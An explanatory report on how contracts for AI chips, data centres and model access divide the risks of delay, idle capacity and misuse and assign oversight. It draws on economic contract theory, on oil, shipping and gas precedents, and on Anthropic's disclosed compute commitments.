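# Contracts for AI compute and model access: who bears the risk and who keeps oversight

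## The parties, the assets and the three contract forms

A compute contract lets one company use another company's AI chips or the data centre around them. A model access contract lets one company use another's trained AI model. In May 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, agreed to use all the capacity of Colossus 1, a data centre with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, as it announced in *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*. SpaceX owns those chips and also develops Grok, a competitor of Claude, and its AI lab kept running on a second supercomputer, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026).

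Such dependence is common, although the rivalry in this case is unusual. Most AI developers use hardware owned by someone else, and many of their customers reach the models through a cloud company that did not build them. The contract largely determines who loses money if the chips arrive late, sit unused or break. It also affects whether the owner of the machines can still see what happens on them, forbid some of it, or stop it.

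In this report, the asset owner is the party that owns the chips, data centre or model that a contract gives access to. The operator runs that asset day to day, and may be the owner, the customer or a third company.

### From chipmaker to final customer

Nvidia and AMD sell graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI calculation. Google has its own AI chips, called TPUs, which Broadcom produces. A chipmaker owns its designs but normally neither owns nor runs the machines once it has sold the hardware, though it may keep a financial stake in them. In *GPU infrastructure* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Clifford Chance, the partner Simon Connor describes manufacturers that guarantee part of the payments lenders expect from the chips' users. Such a guarantee is a backstop, which is a third party's promise to pay, or to take the capacity, if the expected customer does not.

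Financiers, such as banks, private credit funds and bond investors, put up the money before the chips earn anything, but they don't operate the chips. The chips often belong to a special purpose vehicle, a company that exists only to hold them and the contracts that will pay for them. *Why 20% of Neoclouds Won't Survive The AI Boom* (Burch and Margulies, 2026) explains how this works for a neocloud, a newer cloud company that mainly rents out AI chips. The neocloud manages the vehicle, but if it defaults, the lenders and investors can take over the vehicle and collect the customers' payments themselves. They care more about those payments than about the hardware, because GPUs lose value too quickly to make good collateral.

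The landlord owns the land, the building and the power and cooling equipment. Under a colocation lease, it supplies space, electricity and cooling, and the tenant brings its own servers. TeraWulf, for example, has let capacity at a Kentucky campus on a long lease, as Cape Fear Advisors note in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. A separate company can also develop and run the site. Anthropic's share prospectus names Fluidstack as a provider of both services, according to Global Data Center Hub (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*.

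The cloud company usually owns the chips and keeps them working. It may be a neocloud, such as CoreWeave or Lambda, or a hyperscaler, one of the very large general cloud companies (Amazon, Google and Microsoft). Hyperscalers pay for much of their hardware from their own resources, while neoclouds mostly borrow. Cloud companies vary widely in how much they operate. Burch and Margulies report that the most popular purchase is now "bare metal", hardware with no extra software on it. The cloud company then looks after the physical machines, and the customer runs all the software on them. Some large neoclouds also resell capacity from smaller ones under their own name, so a customer may not know whose chips it is using.

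The AI lab owns the model, including its weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model behaves. The lab also decides which jobs run on which chips. It still owns the model when it rents the hardware. Under the SpaceX agreements, for example, Anthropic keeps its content, its models and the related data, according to Tesla Mag's *SpaceX loue 325 000 GPU à Anthropic pour 1,25 milliard par mois*.

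Labs sell some of their output directly and some through a cloud platform that resells it, such as Amazon's Bedrock. The platform owns the customer account and often the machines, but not the model, and it takes a cut of the sales. Tom's Hardware reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that Anthropic books this cut as a sales and marketing cost.

The final customer in the chain, perhaps a bank or a software company, owns its data and runs only its own application. It usually has the lightest obligations of any party. In *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, Kahn (2026) points out that Anthropic owes its suppliers for years ahead, while its customers can leave at any time.

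In practice, one company can hold several positions in this chain. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all supply Anthropic with compute, compete with it, invest in it and buy its products, as Forlini (2026) describes in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. A supplier with that many interests may have reasons to keep scarce chips for itself that a company that only rents out compute would not.

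### Lease, joint venture and service contract

A lease gives the customer the right to use an identified asset for a period in return for rent. The customer runs the asset or hires someone to run it, and the owner may never touch it. For example, banks and the investment firm Blackstone recently agreed to finance a new company that will buy Broadcom chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*.

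In a joint venture, several parties own a company or project together and share its costs, returns and decisions. Meta and the investment firm Blue Owl formed one in 2025 for a large data centre in Louisiana. Shared ownership does not settle who runs the machines, so the partners have to agree on that. In Louisiana, Meta runs them as the venture's tenant, so what it stands to lose depends on both the joint venture agreement and the lease.

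Under a service contract, the provider runs the asset and sells its output, such as computing hours or model responses. Anthropic's purchase of capacity on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, is a service contract for compute. A business that pays Anthropic for each response from Claude has a service contract for a model. The provider may run the machines itself or arrange for another company to do so, and it can often move work between machines without telling the customer.

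### The risks

Late delivery means that the chips, the building or the power arrive after the agreed date. The customer goes without compute, and the owner may have to make loan payments with no income. A contract can require a fixed sum for each day of delay, make payments due only at set milestones, or allow cancellation. Google, which also rents Nvidia chips from SpaceX, may cancel or take fewer chips if SpaceX misses the agreed date and has still not delivered after a short grace period, as Cape Fear Advisors explain in *SpaceX, Adding It Up*.

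Idle capacity is working capacity that nobody uses. It is hard to avoid because labs order compute a year or more before they need it. According to Axios, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a developer conference that the company had planned for tenfold growth in early 2026 but instead grew at an annual rate of 80 times. That error left Anthropic short of chips, but if it had overestimated growth by a similar margin, it would have been paying for many chips it did not need.

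A fixed price hurts the customer when market rates fall and the owner when they rise, as rates for Nvidia's four-year-old H100 chip did in 2026. Running costs also change. Some of Anthropic's power arrangements pass fuel costs on to it without a cap, according to Global Data Center Hub.

An outage is any period in which the machines or the model stop working or fall below the agreed standard. The usual remedy is a service credit, which reduces the customer's bill but may be worth far less than the business the customer lost.

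Obsolescence is the loss of value when better chips appear. Clifford Chance's *Data Centres & AI Compute Infrastructure Insights 2026* (2026) puts the average economic life of a GPU at three to five years and warns that new hardware can change that quickly. The H100's rising rent suggests that old chips can earn rent for longer than a cautious lender would assume, at least while compute is scarce. Relying on that after the shortage ends would be rash.

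Non-payment means the customer cannot or will not pay. A long contract with a weak customer may be worth very little, so lenders to a neocloud also examine the finances of its customers.

Misuse means using chips or a model for something harmful, illegal or contrary to the owner's rules, such as a cyberattack. It differs from the other risks because much of the damage falls on people who never signed the contract, so both signatories may have too little reason to prevent it.

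The table gives the usual starting point for each form. It assumes a service contract under which the customer pays only for what it uses. Later clauses can change almost every entry.

| Risk | Lease | Joint venture | Service contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late delivery | Owner loses rent; tenant lacks compute | Co-owners | Provider loses sales; customer lacks compute |
| Idle capacity | Tenant | Co-owners | Provider |
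| Price changes | Tenant if market rates fall, owner if they rise | Co-owners | Customer if the provider raises its rates, provider if its costs rise |
| Outages | Tenant for the machines, owner for the building | Co-owners | Provider up to the service credit, customer beyond it |
| Obsolescence | Tenant during the term, owner afterwards | Co-owners | Provider |
| Non-payment | Owner | Co-owners and their lenders | Provider |
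| Misuse | Tenant first | Whichever party runs the machines | Customer first, but also the provider |

### Why the label does not settle the matter

A minimum payment is enough to make the "idle capacity" row wrong. Suppose two labs each expect to need 100 units of compute a month. One leases chips for $10 million a month, and the other signs a cloud service contract with a monthly minimum payment of $10 million. If each lab then needs only 60 units, both still owe $10 million, and each unit they use costs about $167,000 instead of $100,000.

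The cloud customer might even be worse off than the tenant if its contract forbids resale and the tenant's lease allows subletting. But unlike the tenant, it has a provider who must repair broken machines.

A duty to pay for a minimum amount of capacity, whether or not the customer uses it, is called take-or-pay and is common in large cloud deals. A Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* describes Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft as payable "regardless of actual usage". Although these are called service contracts, Anthropic bears roughly the same risk of idle capacity as a tenant would.

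The label "take-or-pay" can also mislead, by making the seller's revenue look more secure than it is. In Clifford Chance's briefing, the partner Patrice Navarro warns that service credits and penalties can erode what looks like a firm revenue commitment. A right to terminate for convenience, meaning without giving a reason, can reduce the seller's revenue even more, because a minimum payment protects the seller only while the contract lasts.

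The people who sign a deal may not agree on what to call it. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, described its arrangement with Anthropic as a lease in a post reproduced in *Elon Musk Says SpaceX-Anthropic Deal Has An Expiry Date* (NDTV, 2026), while SpaceX's prospectus uses the term "Cloud Services Agreements" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Under US accounting rules, a contract contains a lease if the customer controls the use of an identified asset for a period in exchange for payment, whatever the contract is called.

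### Three meanings of control

"Control" is a slippery word in these contracts, because it can refer to a legal right, to information or to a switch.

A legal right to restrict lets a party forbid certain uses and claim a remedy if the other side goes ahead. The most common example is a contract term that binds customers to the provider's usage policy, which sets out what they may do with its computers or models. The right has little practical force if nobody notices a breach.

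Each party's ability to see what the other is doing depends on logs, network traffic, power readings, inspections and similar sources. Clifford Chance expects customers to need audit rights to check whether the chips deliver the promised performance. Providers may also learn things about their customers that the contract was not intended to give them. Forlini reports that Anthropic warned investors that its cloud suppliers could "gain insight" into how its business runs.

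Whoever can cut the electricity, disconnect the network or cancel the customer's access keys has the technical power to stop the service. They can do so even when the contract forbids it, and argue about damages afterwards. This is one reason some governments and customers now ask who controls the infrastructure and who can get into it, as well as where their data is stored, a shift described in Clifford Chance's briefing on GPU infrastructure.

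One party rarely has all of these in full. The owner of bare-metal servers can switch them off but may not know what is running on them. A lender can have a legal right to take over a neocloud's chips but no staff who could operate them. An AI lab may ban a dangerous use in its policy and also agree to zero data retention, under which nobody stores the customer's prompts or the model's outputs after processing. The lab can then still object to the banned use, but it has given up much of the evidence it would need to detect it.

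## How economic theory links risk, incentives and control

Two companies that could sign a lease could often sign a service contract or set up a joint venture instead. Economists have long asked why people choose one form over another, and much of their early work was about farms. A landowner can pay a worker a wage, rent the land to a tenant for a fixed sum, or rent it out for a share of the harvest (sharecropping). If the harvest fails, the landowner bears the loss under a wage, the tenant bears it under a fixed rent, and the two split it under sharecropping.

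*Incentives and Risk Sharing in Sharecropping* (Stiglitz, 1974) describes wage, rental and sharecropping contracts with one formula: the worker gets a share of the output plus a fixed payment, which may be negative. The contract is a wage if the share is zero and a rental if it is one. If everyone works equally hard whatever the contract, the choice between them depends only on attitudes to risk. Landlords who don't mind risk will pay wages, and workers who don't mind risk will rent the land.

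A worker on a fixed wage gains nothing from a better harvest, and so has less reason to put in effort. Stiglitz showed that if the landlord can't easily observe that effort, the worker should keep a share of the crop, even if the landlord is willing to bear all the risk. The more strongly the worker responds to incentives, the larger that share should be.

Cheung (1969), in *Transaction Costs, Risk Aversion, and the Choice of Contractual Arrangements*, had already noted that sharing a harvest is costly because the landlord has to find out how big it was. Cheung hypothesized that people choose the contract whose gains from spreading risk most exceed the cost of negotiating and enforcing it.

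### The best share in a simple model

In the standard model of this trade-off, an operator runs an asset for a risk-neutral owner, meaning one that cares only about its average return. The operator chooses a level of effort e, which costs it c·e²/2, so each extra unit of effort costs more than the last. The asset earns e plus random noise with mean zero and variance σ². The operator keeps a share β of the earnings and pays the owner a fixed fee F. A negative F means the owner pays the operator.

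The operator dislikes risk, and the number r measures how much. It holds a fraction β of the noise, so the variance of its income is β²σ², and bearing that risk is as bad for it as losing r·β²·σ²/2 for certain. In money terms, the operator's payoff is:

β·e − F − c·e²/2 − r·β²·σ²/2

One more unit of effort brings the operator β and costs it c·e. It therefore stops at e = β/c. The owner receives (1 − β)·e + F. When the two payoffs are added together the fee cancels out, which leaves a joint surplus of:

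β/c − β²/(2c) − r·β²·σ²/2

A small increase in β raises the surplus at a rate of (1 − β)/c through greater effort and lowers it at a rate of r·β·σ² through extra risk. The two effects are equal at the best share, β* = 1/(1 + r·c·σ²). Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), gives the same formula. The best share is lower if the operator is more risk-averse (higher r), if luck matters more (higher σ²), or if effort responds less to pay (higher c). The fee only determines how the parties divide the surplus.

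With c = 1, r = 0.5 and σ² = 2, the best share is one half:

| Operator's share | Nearest contract form | Effort | Cost of effort | Cost of risk | Joint surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0 | Pure service contract | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| β = 0.5 | Joint venture | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| β = 1 | Lease | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The flat fee produces no effort, and the lease creates so much risk that it cancels out the gain. This result depends heavily on the numbers, though. If σ² is 0.5, the best share is 0.8 and gives a surplus of 0.4, only slightly more than the lease's 0.375. The labels are also approximate, because the operator in the top row works for the owner at a flat fee, whereas a cloud company usually owns the machines it runs.

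One reason to use a constant share is that it gives people less opportunity to game the contract. Holmström gives the example of a salesperson with a monthly target. Once she has met it, or knows she can't, she may push sales into the next month. A constant commission removes that temptation. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1987), in *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives*, showed that linear pay can be the best available scheme, partly because more complicated schemes can be exploited in so many ways. Compute contracts contain many thresholds, such as minimum payments and uptime targets. For example, a provider that already owes the maximum service credit for the month has less reason to hurry a repair.

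### Does the trade-off appear in real contracts?

Cheung had some evidence that sharecropping is more common for riskier crops. In China, it was reportedly more common in wheat regions than in rice regions. In Taiwanese yield data from 1901 to 1950, wheat was the riskier crop in every decade, with a proportional variance roughly 4 to 19 times that of rice.

Allen and Lueck (1999) later tested the theory in *The Role of Risk in Contract Choice*, matching more than 4,000 farm contracts from Nebraska, South Dakota, Louisiana and British Columbia with 10 to 15 years of local crop yields. If sharing exists to spread risk, farmers with riskier crops should share more often. Allen and Lueck found almost no support for this or for the other predictions based on risk. They found somewhat more support for models in which nobody minds risk, but people can shirk or misuse the land in several ways and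 enforcement is costly.

Prendergast's *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* reviewed evidence from other settings and found that stronger incentives tend to go with more uncertainty, the reverse of what the formula implies. He argues that an owner in an uncertain business often doesn't know what the operator should do, so it leaves the decision to the operator and pays for results. The trade-off did appear in a laboratory study by Chowdhury and Karakostas (2019), *An experimental investigation of the ‘tenuous trade-off’ between risk and incentives*, in which people in the owner's position offered lower piece rates and higher fixed wages as risk rose. The mechanism is probably real, but other forces often outweigh it in actual markets, so the formula is an unreliable way to predict which contract an AI lab will sign.

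### Which assumptions fail for compute

Demand is the most obvious problem, because a neocloud can keep every machine running perfectly and still earn little if few customers want them. If uncertainty about demand raised σ² from 2 to 18, the best share in the example would fall from 0.5 to 0.1.

Cutting the share reduces the operator's exposure to luck but also weakens its incentive to work. Holmström's informativeness principle suggests a better approach, in which the contract uses any extra signal that reveals more about what the operator did, including signals about its luck. For example, the price could move with an index of GPU rents.

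But he also warns against fully removing the effect of oil prices from oil executives' pay, since they decide how much to invest. Similarly, an AI lab can't control the market, but it chooses how much compute to order, and the quality of its models affects how much it needs. A lab that paid nothing for idle chips would have an incentive to order too many.

The assumption that the owner is risk-neutral is also doubtful. A neocloud that has borrowed most of the price of its chips can lose them after one bad year, so it may be more risk-averse than its customer. This supports making the customer bear the risk of idle capacity, as a take-or-pay clause does. The argument is weaker for hyperscalers, which rely less on borrowing but still ask for minimum payments. Scarce chips and bargaining power more likely explain why they do.

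Finally, the model has only one kind of effort and one measure of success. In practice, the quality of security and misuse checks is harder to measure than chip-hours. Holmström shows that when a hard-to-measure task competes with an easy-to-measure one for the same people's time, the owner should weaken the incentive for the easy-to-measure task. One of his examples is BP before the Gulf of Mexico oil spill, where successful exploration was easier to measure than safety. By the same reasoning, paying a cloud company more per chip-hour could make it less willing to spend time investigating a suspicious customer.

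### Who decides what the contract leaves out

The discussion so far concerns how to divide money under a contract that covers every outcome. Real contracts leave some outcomes out, and Grossman and Hart (1986) start from this gap in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*. Specific rights are those that the contract spells out. Residual control rights are the rights to decide everything else about how an asset is used, and Grossman and Hart define owning an asset as holding these rights. Their simplest example is a publisher that hires a printer for a fixed number of copies. If the book sells well and the contract has no provision for another print run, the owner of the press decides whether to print more.

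Control in this sense does not depend on payment terms. Grossman and Hart point out that eighteenth-century shoemakers could earn a piece rate whether they worked at home or in a factory, but in the factory they used the owner's machines. Likewise, a cloud customer with a take-or-pay commitment bears a financial risk like a tenant's, since it must pay for capacity even if it doesn't use it, but it has no say over matters that the contract omits.

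Residual rights matter most when one side has made an investment that is worth much less outside the deal. Hart (2017), in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, describes a power plant built next to a coal mine. Ten years later, the plant needs low-ash coal, which costs more to mine and isn't covered by the contract. The mine's owner can demand a high price for switching because bringing coal from elsewhere would be expensive. Economists call this hold-up. The worst damage may come earlier, because a power company that foresees the problem may build somewhere less convenient.

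Suppose an AI lab could save $80 million in computing costs by spending $50 million to adapt its software to one provider's chips. If the lab expects the provider to demand half the savings when they renegotiate, it will keep only $40 million, less than the cost of the work, so it won't adapt the software. The provider also loses, because there are no savings to share. A provider can face the same problem in reverse if it builds a remote data centre for a single tenant.

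Buying the mine protects the power company, but it gives the mine's manager less reason to look for better ways of working, because she now needs permission to try them and the new owner can take much of the gain. Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, extend the analysis to many assets and workers. They find that assets that depend on each other should have the same owner. They also show that an owner can dismiss particular workers, whereas a dissatisfied customer can only stop dealing with the whole firm. A lab that dislikes how a cloud company's staff handle its servers is usually in the customer's position.

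Hart applies the same idea to lenders. Suppose a borrower has $40 and owes $80. Its assets would earn $100 next year if left in place but would sell for only $60 today. The lender may sell them anyway, because it can't trust the borrower to hand over next year's earnings. Assets that hold their value can therefore support longer loans. Chips don't hold their value, which helps explain why neocloud lenders rely more on customers' payments.

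Work by Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole poses a serious objection to the whole approach. They showed that, in theory, contracts could make ownership unnecessary if the parties agreed in advance on a procedure of claims, challenges and large fines that gave both of them a reason to tell the truth about their costs. Hart accepts the logic but knows of no case where anyone has used such a procedure, and he concludes that people are not as rational as the models assume. That conclusion is awkward for the theory, but the practical point about missing terms still holds.

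### The right to decide and the knowledge to use it

An owner can hold every residual right and still have little influence. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Real authority depends on information. In the paper's model, a superior and a subordinate each investigate a set of possible projects. If the superior learns enough, she picks the project she prefers. Otherwise, she approves whatever an informed subordinate suggests, because choosing blindly could be worse.

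Suppose the superior becomes informed 10% of the time and the subordinate 80% of the time, independently of each other. The superior's own choice prevails in 10% of cases. In 72% she approves the subordinate's choice, and in 18% neither knows enough to act. The superior has all of the formal authority but little real authority, and she has even less when she is overloaded or decisions are urgent.

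In this model, subordinates who are supervised more closely expect to be overruled more often, so they put less work into finding good projects. They may also pass on less information if their aims differ a lot from their supervisor's. Customers could react similarly to a cloud company that watches them closely, especially if it also competes with them.

In the model, the uninformed superior is right to approve the proposal only because the two parties' interests overlap enough. That assumption fits misuse poorly, because a customer planning a cyberattack has no such overlap with the owner of the machines. An owner that knows nothing about the work therefore can't safely rely on the customer's judgment.

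Ownership does not necessarily bring knowledge either. Grossman and Hart assume that a company can audit an outside supplier as well as its own subsidiary, although they concede in a footnote that the right to audit may sometimes belong to whoever owns the asset. For bare-metal compute, even that right may not be enough, since inspecting the hardware reveals little about the software.

### Oil fields and ships

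Oil-producing states have tried nearly every arrangement between a lease and a service contract. Under a concession, a company pays for exploration, owns the oil it produces, and pays royalties and taxes. If the wells are dry, it loses its money. Under a production-sharing contract, which Indonesia pioneered in the 1960s, the state keeps ownership of the oil in the ground. The company still pays for exploration, but if it finds oil, it recovers its costs from part of the output and splits the rest with the state. In a joint venture, the state's own oil company normally pays part of the costs. Under a service contract, the state keeps the oil and pays the company a fee.

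In 2009, Iraq agreed to pay BP and the Chinese company CNPC $2 for each extra barrel they produced at its giant Rumaila oil field, about half of what they had first asked for. The fee rewarded them for pumping more, while Iraq kept both the risk and the benefit of changes in the oil price. This is close to Holmström's advice not to tie an operator's pay to things it can't affect. A compute contract could do the same by paying a provider for working chip-hours at a rate that doesn't depend on the market.

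Oil also shows how hold-up can defeat a contract that looks generous at the start. A company can't move a well after drilling it, and in the 1970s many governments raised their share or nationalised the industry. But a state that took over a field still needed people who understood it, and governments set up national oil companies partly to gain that knowledge. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, they were adding real authority to the formal authority they already had.

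Shipping offers a closer parallel to rented chips, because a ship is also a costly machine that can serve many customers. Under a bareboat charter, the customer takes over the ship, hires the crew, maintains the ship and pays for it even when it has no cargo. Under a time charter, the owner supplies the crew and maintains the ship, while the customer decides where it goes, usually buys the fuel, and normally stops paying hire if the ship breaks down.

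Bare-metal compute combines features of two ship charters. The provider handles repairs, as a shipowner does under a time charter, while the customer runs the machines, as a charterer runs the ship under a bareboat charter. The provider therefore has no equivalent of the captain, who gives the owner of a time-chartered ship much of its real authority. The captain works for the owner, travels with the cargo, and can refuse to load something dangerous or enter an unsafe port. Nobody on a cloud company's staff can observe a customer's training run as closely.

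### Gas and coal

The best-known failure of take-or-pay clauses was in natural gas. During the shortages of the 1970s and early 1980s, US pipeline companies signed long contracts at high prices. *Lenape Resources Corporation v. Tennessee Gas Pipeline Company* (1997), a legal note on one of the resulting disputes, describes take-or-pay as a standard feature of many of these contracts. When demand weakened, the pipelines owed money for gas they couldn't sell. The federal energy regulator came to see these liabilities as a major barrier to competition, according to *Take-or-pay provisions in natural gas contracts*.

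Masten and Crocker argued in *Efficient adaptation in long-term contracts* (1985) that a take-or-pay clause gives a gas buyer the right incentive to take or refuse delivery, provided the minimum payment is set correctly. Suppose the contract price is $100 a unit and the seller could get $70 elsewhere. A buyer that owes $30 for refusing a unit will refuse only if the gas is worth less than $70 to it. If it owes the full $100, it may burn gas worth $10 to it when someone else would have paid $70.

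Price controls pushed minimum payments in gas contracts too high. Pipelines couldn't legally outbid each other on price, so they competed by promising to pay for more of the gas, whether they took it or not. *Mitigating Contractual Hazards* (Crocker and Masten, 1988) found that these distorted terms made long commitments significantly more costly and led companies to sign shorter contracts. *Minimum Bill Contracts* (Masten, 1988) nevertheless concluded that minimum payments help the parties adapt when demand is uncertain and each extra unit costs more to supply than the last.

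Gas contracts are an imperfect guide to compute contracts, because gas that a buyer refuses usually stays in the ground and the producer can sell it later. Many gas contracts also let the buyer collect gas it has already paid for. An unused hour on a chip cannot be recovered. This makes a high minimum payment easier to justify for compute, but only if nobody else could have used the hour. When chips are scarce, someone else usually could have, so a ban on resale may waste more than the minimum payment does.

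The best evidence on hold-up, where one party later demands better terms, comes from coal contracts. Joskow (1987), in *Contract Duration and Relationship-Specific Investments*, studied 277 contracts between coal suppliers and electric utilities. The parties committed themselves for longer when investments specific to the relationship mattered more, as one would expect if they were trying to protect themselves from hold-up.

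However, companies choose their investments and their contracts together, so a correlation between them can't show which caused the other. Kacker (2016), in *Regulation and Contract Design*, avoided this problem by studying a 1990 change to the US Clean Air Act that altered how closely some utilities were tied to their suppliers. Where those ties loosened, contracts became shorter and more often had fixed prices. *Contract Renegotiation and Rent Re-distribution* reports that the average length of coal contracts fell from around 14 years in the early 1980s to 8 years in the 1990s, although spot sales still made up only about 15% of the market.

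For compute, these findings suggest long contracts for buildings and power connections, which can't be moved, and shorter ones for standard chips, which can. The chips' short economic life also favors shorter contracts. A ten-year coal contract still delivers coal in its last year, but particular chips would probably stop being useful before a ten-year contract for them ended.

Sharing contracts are also harder to arrange for compute than for oil or farmland. A state can measure how much oil a company pumps and a landlord can weigh a harvest, but the owner of a data centre can't easily measure what a training run was worth, and the lab has good reasons not to reveal it. The enforcement costs Cheung describes would therefore be very high. A share of revenue is easier to enforce when a cloud platform sells model responses to its own customers, because the platform handles the billing.

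## Who pays for unused or late capacity, and who can end the contract

Most compute contracts charge for capacity, regardless of what the customer produces with it. The customer reserves a number of chips, the provider delivers them, and after a start-up period the customer pays a fixed amount until the contract expires or one side ends it. The contract's terms for each step can shift the cost of idle or late chips from one party to the other.

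### What an idle hour costs

A lab that reserves 10,000 chips for a year (8,760 hours) at $2.50 per chip-hour owes $219 million. If it uses the chips only 60% of the time, it still owes the full amount, and each chip-hour it uses effectively costs $4.17.

The lab could instead rent chips on demand and pay only for the hours it uses. At $3.50 an hour, the same work would cost $184 million, which is $35 million less than the reservation. At 90% use, the reservation would have saved $57 million. The two options cost the same at about 71% use, which is the ratio of their hourly prices (2.50/3.50).

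Average use can mislead, because the comparison applies to each chip separately. Suppose the lab needs 6,000 chips all the time and another 4,000 half the time. If it reserved all 10,000, average use would be 80%, which is above 71%. But reserving 6,000 and renting the others only when it needs them would cost $193 million instead of $219 million.

If the lab that uses 60% of its hours can sublet the rest at $1.50 each, it gets back about $53 million, and the reservation becomes cheaper than renting on demand. The right to sublet is worth as much to this lab as a price cut from $2.50 to $1.90 an hour.

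All of this assumes that on-demand chips are available at a known price, which may not be true in a shortage, so a lab that reserves too little can also pay heavily. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026, at a much higher cost than comparable compute under its multi-year deals. Its compute costs rose from 48 to 58 cents per dollar of revenue, and its adjusted operating margin fell from 19% to 15%. Anthropic blamed the fall in margin mainly on the short-term purchases.

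### Before the full bill starts

A customer can reserve capacity before the provider has secured a data centre or financing. Either Anthropic or Lambda can end $34.9 billion of their deal if Lambda doesn't secure its data centre lease in time, according to Tom's Hardware. Nscale has promised only its "best efforts" to obtain financing. Cape Fear Advisors note that Anthropic had about $895.4 billion of commitments by early November, and that $213.8 billion of this either depended on such conditions or came with termination rights. Anthropic expects to pay only $4.3 billion of the $213.8 billion by the end of September 2027.

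These conditions protect Anthropic from paying for chips that never arrive, but they don't provide replacements. Anthropic warns investors that if its suppliers lose access to financing, capacity "may be delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered". A neocloud's customer therefore bears part of the risk that lenders turn the neocloud down.

Under a program it calls Anthropic Direct, Anthropic also secures some data centre space early and orders the chips later, when it knows more about what it needs. This reduces the risk of being stuck with the wrong chips, but Anthropic may still end up paying for an empty building.

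Delivery comes next, followed by acceptance, in which the customer tests the machines and agrees that they perform as promised. Anthropic pays Nscale only for capacity that Nscale has delivered and Anthropic has accepted. Under such terms, a customer whose demand has dropped may keep finding faults to delay payment, and an owner that is short of cash may hand over machines that aren't ready. Objective tests with a deadline limit both problems.

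Suppose the 10,000 chips in the earlier example arrive three months late, and the customer rents replacements at $3.50 an hour:

| When billing starts | Rent the owner receives for the three months | What the customer spends in total |
|---|---|---|
| On acceptance | $0 | $77 million |
| On a fixed date | $55 million | $131 million |

If billing starts on acceptance, the owner loses $55 million of rent. The customer spends $22 million more than it planned, and could lose much more if it can't find replacement chips. Billing on acceptance saves the customer from paying for missing chips, but does not compensate it for a late model or lost customers.

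The end date also affects whether the owner loses rent to a delay. If the term runs for a fixed number of years from acceptance, the owner collects the missing months' rent at the end, when the chips are older. If the contract ends on a set calendar date, the owner loses that rent.

CoreWeave faced a delay like this in 2025, when Core Scientific fell behind schedule on a site it was developing for CoreWeave in Denton, Texas. CoreWeave could not earn money from chips without a working building, and it cut its revenue forecast for the year.

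SpaceX's contract with Google has an unusually clear delivery clause. SpaceX had to deliver about 110,000 chips by 30 September 2026, and Google's full fee of $920 million a month began in October. Google could cancel or shrink its order after one more month, and a smaller order would reduce the fee in proportion. Cape Fear Advisors infer from this timetable that SpaceX had not yet installed the chips when it signed in June. They argue that a seller with working machines would not have given up about $2.76 billion, which is three months at the full rate. The inference is reasonable, although a seller might also give up early fees to win a large customer.

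Large sites open in stages, and the customer pays a reduced fee while capacity builds up, a period often called the ramp. This protects the customer from paying for delays if the fee rises as capacity becomes available. If the full fee instead starts on a set date and the site is only half ready, the customer pays for capacity it cannot yet use.

### Minimum payments in Anthropic's prospectus

After the ramp, any minimum payment applies in full. "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference," Anthropic told investors in a draft prospectus, according to *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a Reuters report published by CNA. Anthropic's contract with Amazon has similar terms.

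What a customer owes for unused capacity depends heavily on the period over which the parties measure a shortfall. A customer might commit to spend $100 million a year for two years, then spend $60 million in the first year and $140 million in the second. The customer owes nothing extra if the contract sets a single $200 million minimum for the whole term, but owes another $40 million for the first year if the contract sets a minimum for each year and gives no credit for later spending.

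Anthropic published its S-1 prospectus on 26 October 2026. The table uses Tom's Hardware's summary of the terms. "Unfixed breach" means a serious breach of contract that the supplier has failed to correct.

| Supplier | Amount | Kind of figure | Term | When the contract can end early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161.2 billion | Rent, excluding interest | Five-year leases, some starting in 2026 and more from 2027 | Only on default |
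| Google | At least $114.5 billion | Minimum | April 2026 to July 2033 | Google's unfixed breach |
| Google and other TPU providers | $125–150 billion | Estimate | Delivery from 2028 to 2031 | Not stated |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | Minimum | May 2026 to April 2036 | Amazon's unfixed breach |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | Minimum | November 2026 to May 2033 | Microsoft's unfixed breach, or for capacity it has not delivered |
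| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | Cap | Into 2033 | Missed delivery or availability targets, or an unfixed breach |
| Lambda | About $41.3 billion | Approximate total | Into 2034 | Either side can end $34.9 billion if Lambda lacks a facility lease; otherwise missed delivery milestones or Lambda's unfixed breach |
| AMD | More than $20 billion | Estimate, with no fixed dollar commitment | First capacity in 2027 | AMD's unfixed breach |
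| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Cap | Into 2029 | Either side on 90 days' notice, after initial periods ending in January and March 2027 |

The minimums are the least Anthropic can pay if its suppliers meet their obligations, and the caps are the most it can pay, so the sum of all the amounts is not its debt. The minimums for Google, Amazon and Microsoft total $269 billion. With the Broadcom rent, Anthropic has to pay about $431 billion even if it has no work for the chips, provided its suppliers deliver.

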